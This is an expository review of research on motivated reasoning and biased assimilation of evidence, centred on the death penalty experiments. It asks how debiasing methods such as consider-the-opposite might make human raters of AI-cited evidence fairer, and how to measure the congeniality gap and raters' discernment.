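# Reducing Motivated Judgment of Evidence: Debiasing Interventions and Their Use with Human Raters

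## The rater's task and how prior views distort it

People tend to judge evidence more favourably when they like its conclusion. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and since the late 1970s they have run experiments to demonstrate it and to find ways of reducing it, known as debiasing interventions. Most of these interventions are simple, such as an instruction, a short writing exercise or a line of text on a screen. They now have a practical use in work on AI systems, because developers and researchers ask paid or unpaid raters to judge what these systems write, including the evidence the systems cite.

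A rater might be shown a user's question about whether the death penalty deters murder, along with an AI system's answer that it does not. Below the answer is a quoted passage, followed by its source, about a study that compared ten pairs of neighbouring states. In each pair, one state had the death penalty and the other did not. The murder rate was higher in the state with the death penalty in eight pairs. The rater must decide whether the passage supports the answer and whether a reader can trust it.

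Neither decision is easy. Ten pairs is a small sample, and another ten might have come out differently. States may also keep the death penalty because they have many murders. These doubts would apply equally if eight of the ten pairs had come out the other way. But a rater who favours the death penalty will probably think of them quickly, while one who opposes it may never look for them. If the supporter marks the passage as weak and the opponent marks it as strong, their ratings reflect their views on the death penalty as well as the strength of the study.

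Motivated evaluation is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome as well as by its quality. Evidence is congenial when its conclusion fits what the rater already believes or wants. Biased assimilation is rating congenial evidence as better made or more convincing than equally good uncongenial evidence.

Ratings matter because, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model toward the outputs that people rate highly. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, point out that this common practice depends on people's ability to detect and correct the model's errors, and that strong prior beliefs can interfere with that ability.

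Their own experiment comes close to the rater's task. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, who judged claims about the disease as true or false before and after an exchange with an AI adviser that cited sources. In 448 sessions, a single adviser (GPT-4o, now an old model) argued for an assigned position that was wrong about half the time. When the adviser argued for the correct answer, judges ended up with that answer in 90% of sessions if they had held it at the start, and in 75% if they had not. When it argued for the wrong answer, judges ended up with the wrong answer in 81% of sessions if they had started with it, and in 51% if they had not. Part of the difference that starting views made is not bias, since a person may have good reasons for a first answer and needs no persuading to keep it.

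### Motive, carelessness and ignorance

A rater can have both an accuracy motive, which is the wish to reach the true answer, and a directional motive, which is the wish to reach a particular one. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, trace the distinction to the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who in 1990 counted "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning as a possible source of bias. Some researchers treat the two motives as opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one means less of the other. Hutmacher and colleagues think it more plausible that the motives vary separately, because people often hold several goals together, even contradictory ones. If so, a rater who sincerely wants to be correct could still be biased by a wish for a particular answer.

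Directional motives need not be political. A coffee drinker has one when reading that coffee is unhealthy. The wish to save effort can be another, since a rater paid by the task may hope that a passage checks out if "supported" is the quicker verdict. But these motives are probably strongest when a view is part of someone's identity. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a survey experiment with American adults, found that biased assimilation was strongest for attitudes people held on moral grounds. The stronger their moral conviction, the higher they rated expert evidence on their own side. Part of the distortion is therefore leniency, which will be missed if raters are checked only for unfair rejections of good evidence.

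A careless rater skims, and the resulting errors should fall on welcome and unwelcome evidence alike. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that participants argued against opposing points on gun control and affirmative action but accepted their own side's points uncritically. A motivated rater may therefore examine unwelcome evidence more carefully than anyone else on the panel. Attention checks will not catch this bias, and time spent on an item is a poor sign of fairness.

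Raters' bias does not come only from a lack of knowledge. *Evaluations of science are robustly biased by identity concerns* reports three preregistered experiments with 644 participants, who more readily believed scientific findings that fitted how they already saw themselves. In two of the experiments, participants first took a brief tutorial on the ecological fallacy, the mistake of reading a finding about a group as a finding about each of its members. The tutorial did not reduce the bias. More extensive training might still help, but this result is a reason to doubt that a page on research methods in the rater guidelines will be enough.

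Knowledge can also produce a gap, because someone who has read widely on a question has grounds to doubt a result that contradicts everything else they have read. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, notes that not every bias in reading research is improper. Distinguishing reasonable doubt from motivated doubt is a hard measurement problem.

### The death penalty experiment

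Much of the later work starts from one experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper ran with students at Stanford and reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). Guess and Coppock repeated it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), and their online appendix sets out the original procedure step by step.

In class, 151 undergraduates answered three questions: whether they supported the death penalty, whether they believed it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their view. The researchers picked 48 whose answers were strong and consistent, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student then read about two invented studies. One concluded that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One compared neighbouring states, as in the rater's example above, and the other compared crime rates before and after states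 adopted the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither conclusion had the better method overall.

The student first read a card that gave only the study's result, and reported any change of mind on a scale from -8 to 8. Another card described the method and the criticisms that others had supposedly made of it. The student then rated, also from -8 to 8, how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was as evidence. After writing a short essay explaining the ratings, the student again reported any change of mind, then repeated these steps with the other study.

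The table gives the mean ratings from 1979 beside those from the replication.

| Mean rating (-8 to 8) | Proponents, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Proponents, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well conducted: study for deterrence | 1.5 | -2.1 | 4.02 | -0.56 |
| Well conducted: study against deterrence | -1.6 | -0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | -1.8 | 3.24 | -2.81 |
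| Convincing: study for deterrence | 1.4 | -2.1 | 4.00 | -1.54 |
| Convincing: study against deterrence | -1.8 | 0.1 | -0.10 | 0.68 |
| Difference | 3.2 | -2.2 | 4.10 | -2.22 |

The rows marked "difference" show the congeniality gap, the difference between ratings of the same evidence when its result is congenial and when it is not. The sign is negative for opponents only because the ratings are subtracted in the same order for both groups. All four gaps in 1979 were statistically significant. The proponents' gap of about three points covers almost a fifth of the scale. The opponents rated all the evidence harshly, putting the quality of even the study they agreed with slightly below zero, and their bias shows only when their ratings of the two results are compared.

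Guess and Coppock's replication used 118 people (50 proponents and 68 opponents) from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept the 1979 format and questions but moved the dates of the invented studies forward to 2012. The four gaps differ from the originals by about half a point on average, well within sampling error. That is an unusually close match for a 35-year-old experiment, and online workers are much closer to today's raters than Stanford students were.

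The online participants, however, rated the quality of the studies between 1.5 and 2.6 points higher, possibly because they answered with on-screen sliders. The gap stayed roughly the same despite these higher ratings, so a panel's average rating indicates little about its bias.

### Biased ratings and sensible beliefs

Lord and colleagues also concluded that the same mixed evidence moves people who disagree further apart, an effect called attitude polarization. This conclusion has held up less well than their finding of biased assimilation. After reading both studies, proponents reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported that they had moved 1.7 points further against it. These are changes in people's opinions, which are separate from the marks they give the evidence, where biased assimilation occurs.

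Self-reported polarization also appeared in the replication, and was larger there. But people may not know how their own views have changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) likewise found substantial biased assimilation, along with self-reported polarization. According to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication that measured attitudes directly, before and after the reading, has found polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 replication, however, describes polarization as real but infrequent.

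Guess and Coppock think the deeper flaw in the 1979 study was its design. Every student read the same mixed pair of studies, so there was no comparison group. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 686 people to one of six pairs of reports, ranging from two that found deterrence, through mixed and inconclusive pairs, to two that found the opposite. The 118 people in the replication were those assigned the mixed pair.

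Proponents and opponents of the death penalty both moved toward the evidence they received. In both groups, reading two reports supporting deterrence, rather than two denying it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale. It raised support for the death penalty less, by 0.68 points among proponents and, according to the corrected figure in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, 0.23 among opponents, whose estimates are too small to distinguish from zero. Reading one report on each side did not spread opinions significantly more than reading two inconclusive reports. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide a few people whose views hardened against the evidence, but there was no sign that any group's did.

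Guess and Coppock cite Gerber and Green (1999) for the point that a person can update on evidence while rating it as poor. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, the 1999 paper, analysed biased assimilation and polarization with a formal model that covers both biased learners and learners who follow Bayes' rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, a person updates the odds they give a claim by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks it 80% likely that executions deter murder, which is odds of 4 to 1. The supporter then reads a contrary study to which a fair reader would give a ratio of 1/3, so the odds should fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. Instead, the supporter dislikes the result, decides that the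 study is shoddy, and gives it a ratio of 2/3, so the odds fall only to 8 to 3, or 73%. The belief has moved in the right direction, but not far enough, and the rating of the study is still unfair. The belief would move in the wrong direction only if the supporter gave the study a ratio above 1, treating it as evidence for deterrence, and few people seem to go that far.

The belief change is encouraging for anyone worried about democratic debate, but it matters little for a rating task, which collects raters' judgments of the evidence, not their opinions of the death penalty. The figures from 1979 give some idea of how biased ratings can distort a dataset.

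Imagine a panel with three proponents for every opponent, all rating quality as the students did. The study for deterrence gets a mean of 0.6 and the study against it gets -1.3. Now reverse the proportions, and the means become -1.2 and -0.6. The ranking flips. A model trained on one panel's ratings would learn to prefer the opposite citation from a model trained on the other's, though nobody on either panel was careless and most of them may have gone home with slightly better beliefs than they came with. (The researchers chose those students for their strong views, so an ordinary panel would probably lean less.)

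### Where the interventions act

Five interventions, used at different points in the task, are meant to make such ratings fairer. In self-affirmation, the rater writes briefly about a valued part of life before seeing any evidence. This is meant to make an unwelcome finding less threatening to the rater's sense of identity, which lies behind part of the bias according to *When Beliefs Yield*. Predecisional accountability also begins before the evidence. The rater is told that they will have to justify their judgment to someone, ideally someone whose views they don't know, which is meant to make them read more even-handedly. An accuracy prompt is a brief cue, given just as the rater turns to the item, that draws attention to whether the information is true. In perspective taking, the rater imagines, while reading, how a particular other person sees the issue. Consider-the-opposite (*Considering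 the opposite*) is applied at the verdict, when the rater asks how the same study would have looked if its result had pointed the other way.

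## How to measure the distortion before trying to reduce it

Before testing whether any of these interventions works on a panel of raters, the task designer needs to measure the panel's bias. A low mark for an unwelcome study is not enough to show bias, because the study may be poor. Researchers avoid this problem with an outcome-switching design, in which they write two versions of one study with the same method, the same sample and almost the same wording, but opposite results. In the death penalty example, eight of the ten pairs would count against deterrence in one version and for it in the other.

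A rater who saw both versions would notice that only the result differed, so each rater sees one version, chosen at random. (The students in 1979 could rate both results because each came with a different method.) Because the assignment is random, any difference between the average ratings beyond sampling error is an effect of the result.

### The congeniality gap

The designer also needs to know which result each rater would welcome, which takes one or two questions about the rater's views. The gap can then be worked out for each camp and averaged:

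- Proponents' gap = their mean rating of the study for deterrence − their mean rating of the study against it
- Opponents' gap = their mean rating of the study against deterrence − their mean rating of the study for it
- Congeniality gap per side = (proponents' gap + opponents' gap) ÷ 2

The quality ratings in Guess and Coppock's replication give a total of 6.05 (3.24 + 2.81), or about 3 points per side. The 1979 ratings give a total of 4.9 (3.1 + 1.8), or about 2.5 per side.

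Averaging the two camps' gaps removes an error that switching the outcome does not. However carefully the researchers match the two versions, all raters may think one is better, perhaps because its result is less surprising. Suppose that all raters score the study for deterrence *b* points higher for such a reason. The proponents' gap is then *b* points too large and the opponents' gap *b* points too small, so the errors cancel in the average. In 1979 the proponents' gap was 1.3 points larger than the opponents'. The proponents may have been more biased, or students in both camps may have thought the study for deterrence was about 0.65 points better. The ratings fit either explanation. A panel of only proponents would have put the gap at 3.1, with no way to check it.

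The gap also doesn't show which ratings are wrong. A gap of three points per side could mean that raters are too generous to welcome results, too harsh on unwelcome ones, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a baseline, such as ratings from people with no stake in the question, or blinded ratings like those Celniker (2022) used in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*.

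### How large the gap usually is

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 US experiments on political topics, with 18,815 participants in total. They included an experiment only if the welcome and unwelcome versions were almost identical and participants judged the information itself. This excluded Taber and Lodge's work, because their arguments for and against gun control differed in content. In about half of the included experiments, the researchers changed only the source, for instance by attributing the same welfare policy to Democrats or to Republicans.

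The average correlation between congeniality and rating was .245, with a 95% confidence interval from .208 to .280. That corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.5, or half a standard deviation. Liberals (.235) and conservatives (.255) were about equally biased. Bias was slightly higher for scientific evidence (.268) than for policies and politicians' behaviour (.235), but the difference was not significant.

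The correlations behind these averages ranged from almost zero to .70, and Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a comparable experiment could lie between .003 and .486. The 1979 experiment's correlation of .643 was the second largest of the 51, probably in part because the researchers had picked students with strong views. The other five samples that judged evidence or arguments about the death penalty gave correlations between .08 and .29. Anyone who plans a trial around the 1979 figure will probably recruit too few raters.

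The average may also be somewhat too high. Published experiments had a mean of .266 and the nine unpublished ones .139, although a standard test for missing small studies found no sign of any. Given this spread, a designer has to measure the gap for a new panel rather than take it from the literature.

### Why a fair rater can show a gap

Baron and Jost (2019) objected in *False Equivalence* that these experiments do not show bias, because it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs". For example, it is sensible to doubt a thermometer that reads 40°C on a snowy day.

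Suppose a rater is 80% sure that a policy works and reads a short account of a study of it. The account gives few details of the method, and the rater thinks the study is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one 50%.

A good study has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 chance of finding that the policy works, and a worthless one has a 0.5 chance. Since the rater began by thinking the two equally likely, a study that finds the policy works has a 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5) chance of being good, or about 60%. A good study has only a 0.26 chance of finding that the policy does not work, so a study with that finding has a 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5) chance of being good, or about 34%.

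The rater has no wish for either answer but still trusts the study much more when it agrees with their view. Someone 80% sure that the policy fails would show the same gap in reverse, so an outcome-switching experiment on two honest camps would record a congeniality gap of about 25 percentage points. Stronger opinions widen the gap, and a rater who is 95% sure that the policy works would have 63% trust in the study if it agreed and 22% if it disagreed. A gap that grows with the strength of people's views therefore does not prove that their judgment is motivated.

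The fair gap shrinks when raters can inspect the study. If a full description of the method had already made the first rater 95% sure that the study was good, the result would raise that figure only to 97% or lower it only to 91%. This matters for rating AI systems' answers because a citation often comes with only a sentence or two of quoted text, so raters can reasonably be quite unsure whether the study is good.

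Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe a related difficulty. A person who doubts climate change may dismiss a scientific report because its conclusion is unwelcome, or because they generally distrust the scientists who wrote it. The rating is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A distrustful reader who already wants the truth needs a source that meets their standards, and an exercise aimed at motives will do little.

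Ditto and colleagues anticipated the Bayesian objection and answered it at length in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019). They argue that under Bayes' rule, a prior belief should affect what a person concludes after reading a study, but the rule does not justify judging the study's validity by whether it fits that belief. A person who always judged studies that way could never discover a mistake.

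They are right about how much weight the evidence should carry. In the example, a finding that the policy does not work has a likelihood ratio of 3/7 for all readers who agree on how often studies are good. It should lower the rater's confidence that the policy works from 80% to 63%. A rater who first cuts the chance that the study is good to 34%, and then weighs the finding accordingly, has used the prior belief twice and ends at about 70%. But the same arithmetic shows that a fair rater may still *report* less confidence in the study. Credibility ratings record that reported confidence, so the objection still holds for some questions that researchers ask.

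The reply also includes a survey of 401 online workers. More than 90% regarded each pattern of this kind as bias, and 98% said the same of rating a study's methods by whether its results suited one's politics. The survey can't settle what is rational, but it suggests that raters will accept the standard if the guidelines state it. Cases where a prior belief has little bearing on the judgment are more persuasive. In one experiment, people who watched a video of a protest were more likely to see the same behaviour as intimidation when they opposed the cause, with a correlation of .366. Another of the reply's examples, in which people judge an identical ballot mark valid or invalid depending on the candidate, is weaker evidence because the effect in the same researchers' meta-analysis was only .041.

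Ditto et al. concede that people who know little about a subject can reasonably rely on what they already believe. Their original meta-analysis also described a "catch-22": experimenters have to change some information to change what people want to be true, and that information may itself be a reason to judge differently.

### Wording the question

The dispute affects how the question to raters should be worded. A rater asked "How credible is this study?" may properly take the result into account. "How sound was the method?" is better, but a rater can still infer a hidden flaw from a surprising finding. The safest wording limits the rater to the method as described, such as "Going only by the method described here, how well could this study answer the question, whatever it found?" A designer who also needs an overall credibility rating can ask for it separately and calculate a gap for each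 question. A gap on the narrower question is much harder to defend as a reasonable response to the result.

Careful question wording improves the measurement but doesn't remove raters' bias. In Guess and Coppock's replication, the gap per side was 3.0 points when participants rated how well the researchers had conducted the study, and 3.2 when they rated how convincing it was. In the original 1979 study, the gaps were 2.5 and 2.7. If fair inference from prior beliefs explained most of the gap, the gap should have been clearly larger for convincingness. Participants seem to have answered both questions from one overall impression.

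### Separating motive from prior belief

Another way to answer the Bayesian objection is to give people a motive unrelated to what they know. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, did this with sports-style teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, over 600 Americans took a sham personality test that placed them at random in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true or false, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

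Participants were more willing to accept statements that flattered their own team. Because they were assigned to teams at random, the teams did not differ in what they knew about the two countries. Motive alone can therefore produce a gap in acceptance, even when the loyalty is only minutes old. The experiment can't show how much of the gap on a subject like the death penalty comes from motive, because supporters and opponents also know and believe different things.

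Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found much less evidence of motivated reasoning among people who only evaluate. Their test relies on Bayes' rule, under which the order in which a person learns two facts should not affect the final belief. Participants judged real American ballot propositions. Some learned which party's politicians backed the proposition before reading reasons for or against it, and others afterwards. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have more effect when it comes first.

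It did not, though participants still rated reasons that fit their earlier views as more persuasive. An experimenter with only those ratings would have reported a congeniality gap and might have called it motivated reasoning.

In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%, so knowing their side in advance had changed what they took from the same information.

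The null result in the first experiment may not apply to issues like abortion or the death penalty. The propositions had supporters in both parties, so few participants can have cared about them as strongly. Williams (2023) argues in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* that strong partisans are always arguing in a sense, because party loyalty unconsciously makes them act as the party's press secretaries. Still, a rating task that asks people to commit to a verdict and defend it before they have read the evidence may create some of the bias it is meant to measure.

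### A smaller gap or better discernment

Raters must also be able to tell good evidence from bad, and the congeniality gap does not measure that. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, tested both at once. Participants stated their beliefs about eight political claims and rated the quality of a short argument about each. Some arguments offered relevant evidence, and others relied on fallacies such as circular reasoning. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that, in the first experiment, agreement with the conclusion affected ratings roughly three times as much as argument quality did.

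The third experiment included a near-perfect outcome switch. The researchers arranged essentially the same sentences, some supporting a claim and some opposing it, into one argument with a left-leaning conclusion and another with a right-leaning one. Neither argument made much sense, but participants on each side rated the one that ended in their favour higher. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of split among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

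In the second experiment, participants gave much the same ratings whether they stated their beliefs before or after judging the arguments. This helps designers of rating tasks decide when to ask raters for their own views, since asking beforehand might have prompted raters to use those views.

In a follow-up with 112 participants, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, recorded beliefs on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of agreement with a claim raised the rating of an argument for it by 0.20 on a six-point scale, or 1.2 points from one extreme of belief to the other. A good argument scored only 0.68 points above one that contradicted itself. (A slope of this kind is a useful substitute for the gap when many raters have mild views and fit neither camp.)

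The relative effects of opinion and quality depend on the materials, so these figures don't establish that opinion matters more. The 1.2 points cover the entire range of belief, while the 0.68 points cover the difference between two kinds of argument that the researchers chose to write. Quality would have had a larger effect if the bad arguments had been more obviously bad. The follow-up's more useful finding is that belief and quality did not interact. Participants marked the self-contradictory arguments down by about the same amount whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. Their beliefs raised or lowered all their ratings but had little effect on how well they distinguished good arguments from bad ones.

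In *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023) use signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, to measure separately how well people distinguish true claims from false ones and how readily they accept claims that suit their side. A rater might, for example, approve 90% of sound studies and 50% of unsound ones when the result is welcome, but 50% and 10% when it is unwelcome. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, converts each percentage to a position on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first, which gives 1.28 for both welcome and unwelcome results. This rater distinguishes sound from unsound studies equally well in both cases but sets a higher bar for approving unwelcome ones.

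An intervention can therefore improve one measure while worsening the other. The table gives invented average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Discernment is the average difference in rating between sound and unsound studies.

| What raters do | Sound, welcome | Sound, unwelcome | Unsound, welcome | Unsound, unwelcome | Gap | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate as usual | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
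| Retreat to the middle of the scale | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Look harder for what they hope to find | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold all studies to nearly the same standard | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

An instruction that makes raters nervous about seeming biased could produce the second row. The gap almost disappears, so anyone who measured only the gap would call the intervention a success, but the ratings become nearly useless for teaching a model which evidence to cite. The third row could come from asking raters to read more carefully. They notice real strengths in studies they like and real flaws in studies they dislike, so discernment improves but the gap grows.

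To fill in such a table, the designer needs four versions of each study, combining a sound or unsound method with a result that points either way. The flaw in the unsound version should be one that experts agree on and raters could find on the screen. Lord and colleagues varied the result but kept the overall quality equal, so their data can be used to measure a gap but not discernment.

Sound studies with unwelcome conclusions deserve particular attention. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes a study of political news in which people were more likely to disbelieve true stories that challenged their politics than to believe false ones that supported them. A test could miss much of this bias if it consists mostly of bad citations, the natural choice for catching an AI system's errors.

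## Asking raters to consider the opposite result

A rater who marks down a study with an unwelcome result for its small sample has no way of noticing a double standard. The objection is valid, and the rater doesn't see an equally small study with a welcome result, which they would not have marked down.

Consider-the-opposite is meant to make raters imagine the same study with the opposite result. *Considering the opposite*, the 1984 paper that introduced the technique, attributes several biases in social judgment to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Francis Bacon first described this failure. If the paper is right, raters are biased because they looked for flaws in one case and not the other, not because they lack goodwill. Asking them to be fair should then achieve little, because most raters think they already are.

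### The 1984 experiments

Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this idea in two parallel experiments with 150 participants in total. One experiment tested biased assimilation again, using the death penalty studies. They told some participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the study the same rating if exactly the same study had produced results supporting the other side. They told other participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence.

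The other experiment examined how people check an impression of someone's personality. A person who suspects that a new acquaintance is an extravert will tend to ask about parties, not quiet evenings at home. Even a shy person has something to say about parties, so the answers seem to confirm the suspicion. Considering the opposite, that the acquaintance is an introvert, should lead to a better mix of questions.

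The researchers prompted people to consider the opposite in two ways, with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than being told to be fair did.

That comparison helps to rule out the possibility that participants were only trying to please the researcher. Participants in experiments often do what they think the researcher wants, and telling them to "be unbiased" makes that very plain. If this explained the results, the appeal to fairness should have worked at least as well as asking them to consider the opposite result.

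Participants could still be complying in a subtler way. The appeal to fairness only gives people a goal, but consider-the-opposite also tells them what a fair set of ratings would look like. Participants who rate one study whose result they like and one whose result they dislike, as the students did in 1979, can follow the instruction by giving both similar marks, without examining either more carefully. This is harder when each rater sees only one version, but a rater can still try to avoid seeming biased by choosing a mark near the middle.

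*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of debiasing methods, describes two such mechanisms. People who have two possibilities in mind may choose an answer between them, or thinking of alternatives may make them less certain, so that they choose a middle answer to express their doubt. Either mechanism would shrink the congeniality gap but also reduce discernment, so a trial of consider-the-opposite needs to measure both.

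### The 2023 registered report

Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield (2009) asked whether psychologists could reduce ideological extremism by debiasing the general public. They saw confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that fit existing beliefs, as an important cause of extremism. But they thought psychologists had done relatively little about the problem.

Lilienfeld later helped run a direct test, which Whitt, Tullett and colleagues (2023) published as *Weakening the ideological immune system*. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan after reviewing it, before the researchers collected the data, and would publish the result whether or not the techniques worked. At least one member of the team had publicly argued for this kind of intervention, so the project was unlikely to be an attempt to discredit it.

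The researchers compared a control group with groups that received one of three treatments: consider-the-opposite, psychoeducation (teaching people about the bias itself), or social norms (information about what other people do or approve of). They then measured biased assimilation and selective exposure, the tendency to choose reading material that agrees with one's views.

The control group showed both biased assimilation and selective exposure, so the treatments could have reduced either. None of the three treatments significantly reduced biased assimilation. The social norms treatment reduced selective exposure, but Whitt and colleagues found little evidence that the other two did.

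Selective exposure matters less in most rating tasks because the task designer chooses what raters read. It matters more when raters can search the web or choose which of an answer's sources to open. Telling these raters that good raters open sources on both sides might help, but the social norms result gives no reason to expect them to rate those sources more fairly.

### Why the two results might differ

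The 1984 study may have exaggerated the effect. Its 150 participants were split across two experiments and several conditions, so each comparison relied on a few dozen people at most. Small experiments reach statistical significance mainly when the effect is very large or chance has inflated it, and journals have long favored significant results. The registered report avoided that bias because journals accept such reports before the results are known.

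But the 2023 result doesn't show that the instruction has no effect, because a useful reduction in bias can easily fail to reach significance. Suppose that each arm of a trial has *n* raters, each rater gives one rating, and half see a welcome result. If the spread of individual ratings is one unit, the standard error of the gap in each arm is 2/√*n*, and the standard error of the difference between two arms' gaps is √(8/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of size *δ*, the trial needs *δ* to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

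*n* ≈ 63 / *δ*²

The average gap in Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis was about half a standard deviation. An instruction that removed all of it would need about 250 raters per arm to show up reliably. An instruction that removed half of it would need about 1,000. The 51 experiments in that meta-analysis had about 370 participants each on average, so an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss an instruction that halves the bias. (Designs in which each person rates several studies need fewer people.)

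The strength of people's views may also matter. Participants with strong opinions about the death penalty have a large gap, so there is more room to reduce it than in an ordinary online sample with milder opinions. Timing may matter too. The 1984 participants had to apply the question at each step of their evaluation, while a person who reads an instruction once, before seeing the evidence, may have forgotten it by the time it is needed.

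These explanations could both be true, and the existing results can't distinguish between them. Someone designing a rating task should give more weight to the registered report, because its result was not selected for publication and so better predicts what a brief instruction will do. Consider-the-opposite takes little effort to add and has a plausible mechanism, so it is worth testing on a panel, but a designer should not assume that it works.

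Research on a related instruction gives another reason for caution. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people's political positions became more moderate after they tried to explain, step by step, how a policy would work. The exercise was meant to make people realise how little they understood. In three preregistered replications, Crawford and Ruscio (2021, *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*) found that participants did report understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were no more moderate.

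So the first step of the proposed mechanism worked, but the final one did not. The same could happen with consider-the-opposite. Raters might sincerely imagine the reverse result, and even write thoughtful comments about it, while their ratings stay as biased as before. We therefore can't conclude that the instruction helped just because raters followed it.

### Better results with anchoring

The technique has a stronger record against anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just considered. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested it on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked what it was worth, mentioning that he had thought of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. He told half of the experts that a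 friend thought 5,000 was too high, or 2,800 too low, and asked them for arguments against the figure.

Even with the car in front of them, experts who were not asked to argue against the figure gave average estimates of 2,520 marks after the low figure and 3,563 after the high one, a difference of 1,043. Experts who were asked to argue against it averaged 2,783 and 3,130, a difference of 347. Asking for counterarguments therefore reduced the figure's effect by about two-thirds, though the size of that reduction is uncertain because each group had only 15 experts.

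Mussweiler and colleagues contrast this with earlier attempts to reduce anchoring, in which neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning about the bias had worked. To correct for a bias after a warning, a person needs to know its direction and size. Listing reasons against the anchor doesn't require that knowledge, because the reasons bring neglected information to mind. This resembles the 1984 explanation of why telling people to be fair has so little effect.

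Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a much larger online test with 1,221 British public managers and employees. Participants set the maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email in one scenario and rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100 in the other. Each scenario contained a low or a high anchor, and some participants had to give two reasons why the anchor was too low or too high.

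| Mean answer | After low anchor | After high anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email, no reasons | 3.69 | 23.73 | 20.04 |
| Days to answer an email, two reasons | 5.20 | 19.00 | 13.80 |
| Performance rating, no reasons | 69.69 | 88.24 | 18.55 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.73 | 81.56 | 9.83 |

Giving two reasons reduced the anchoring effect by 31% in the first scenario and 47% in the second. All four shifts were statistically significant, with effect sizes from *d* = 0.23 to 0.76. These participants resemble a panel of raters more than car dealers do, since they worked alone, on a screen, for pay. However, the researchers used simplified fictional scenarios and expected that the effects might be smaller in real work.

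These results may not carry over to motivated evaluation. A car dealer has no reason to want the car to be worth 5,000 marks and loses nothing by admitting the figure is too high, but a rater who dislikes a study's conclusion may come up with a reason to trust the study and then give that reason no weight.

The researchers also knew which way each anchor would pull, so they could ask for reasons in the other direction. The designer of a rating task cannot tell which way a rater will lean without knowing that rater's views. If a study favours the death penalty, for example, a supporter needs help finding its flaws, while an opponent needs help finding its strengths.

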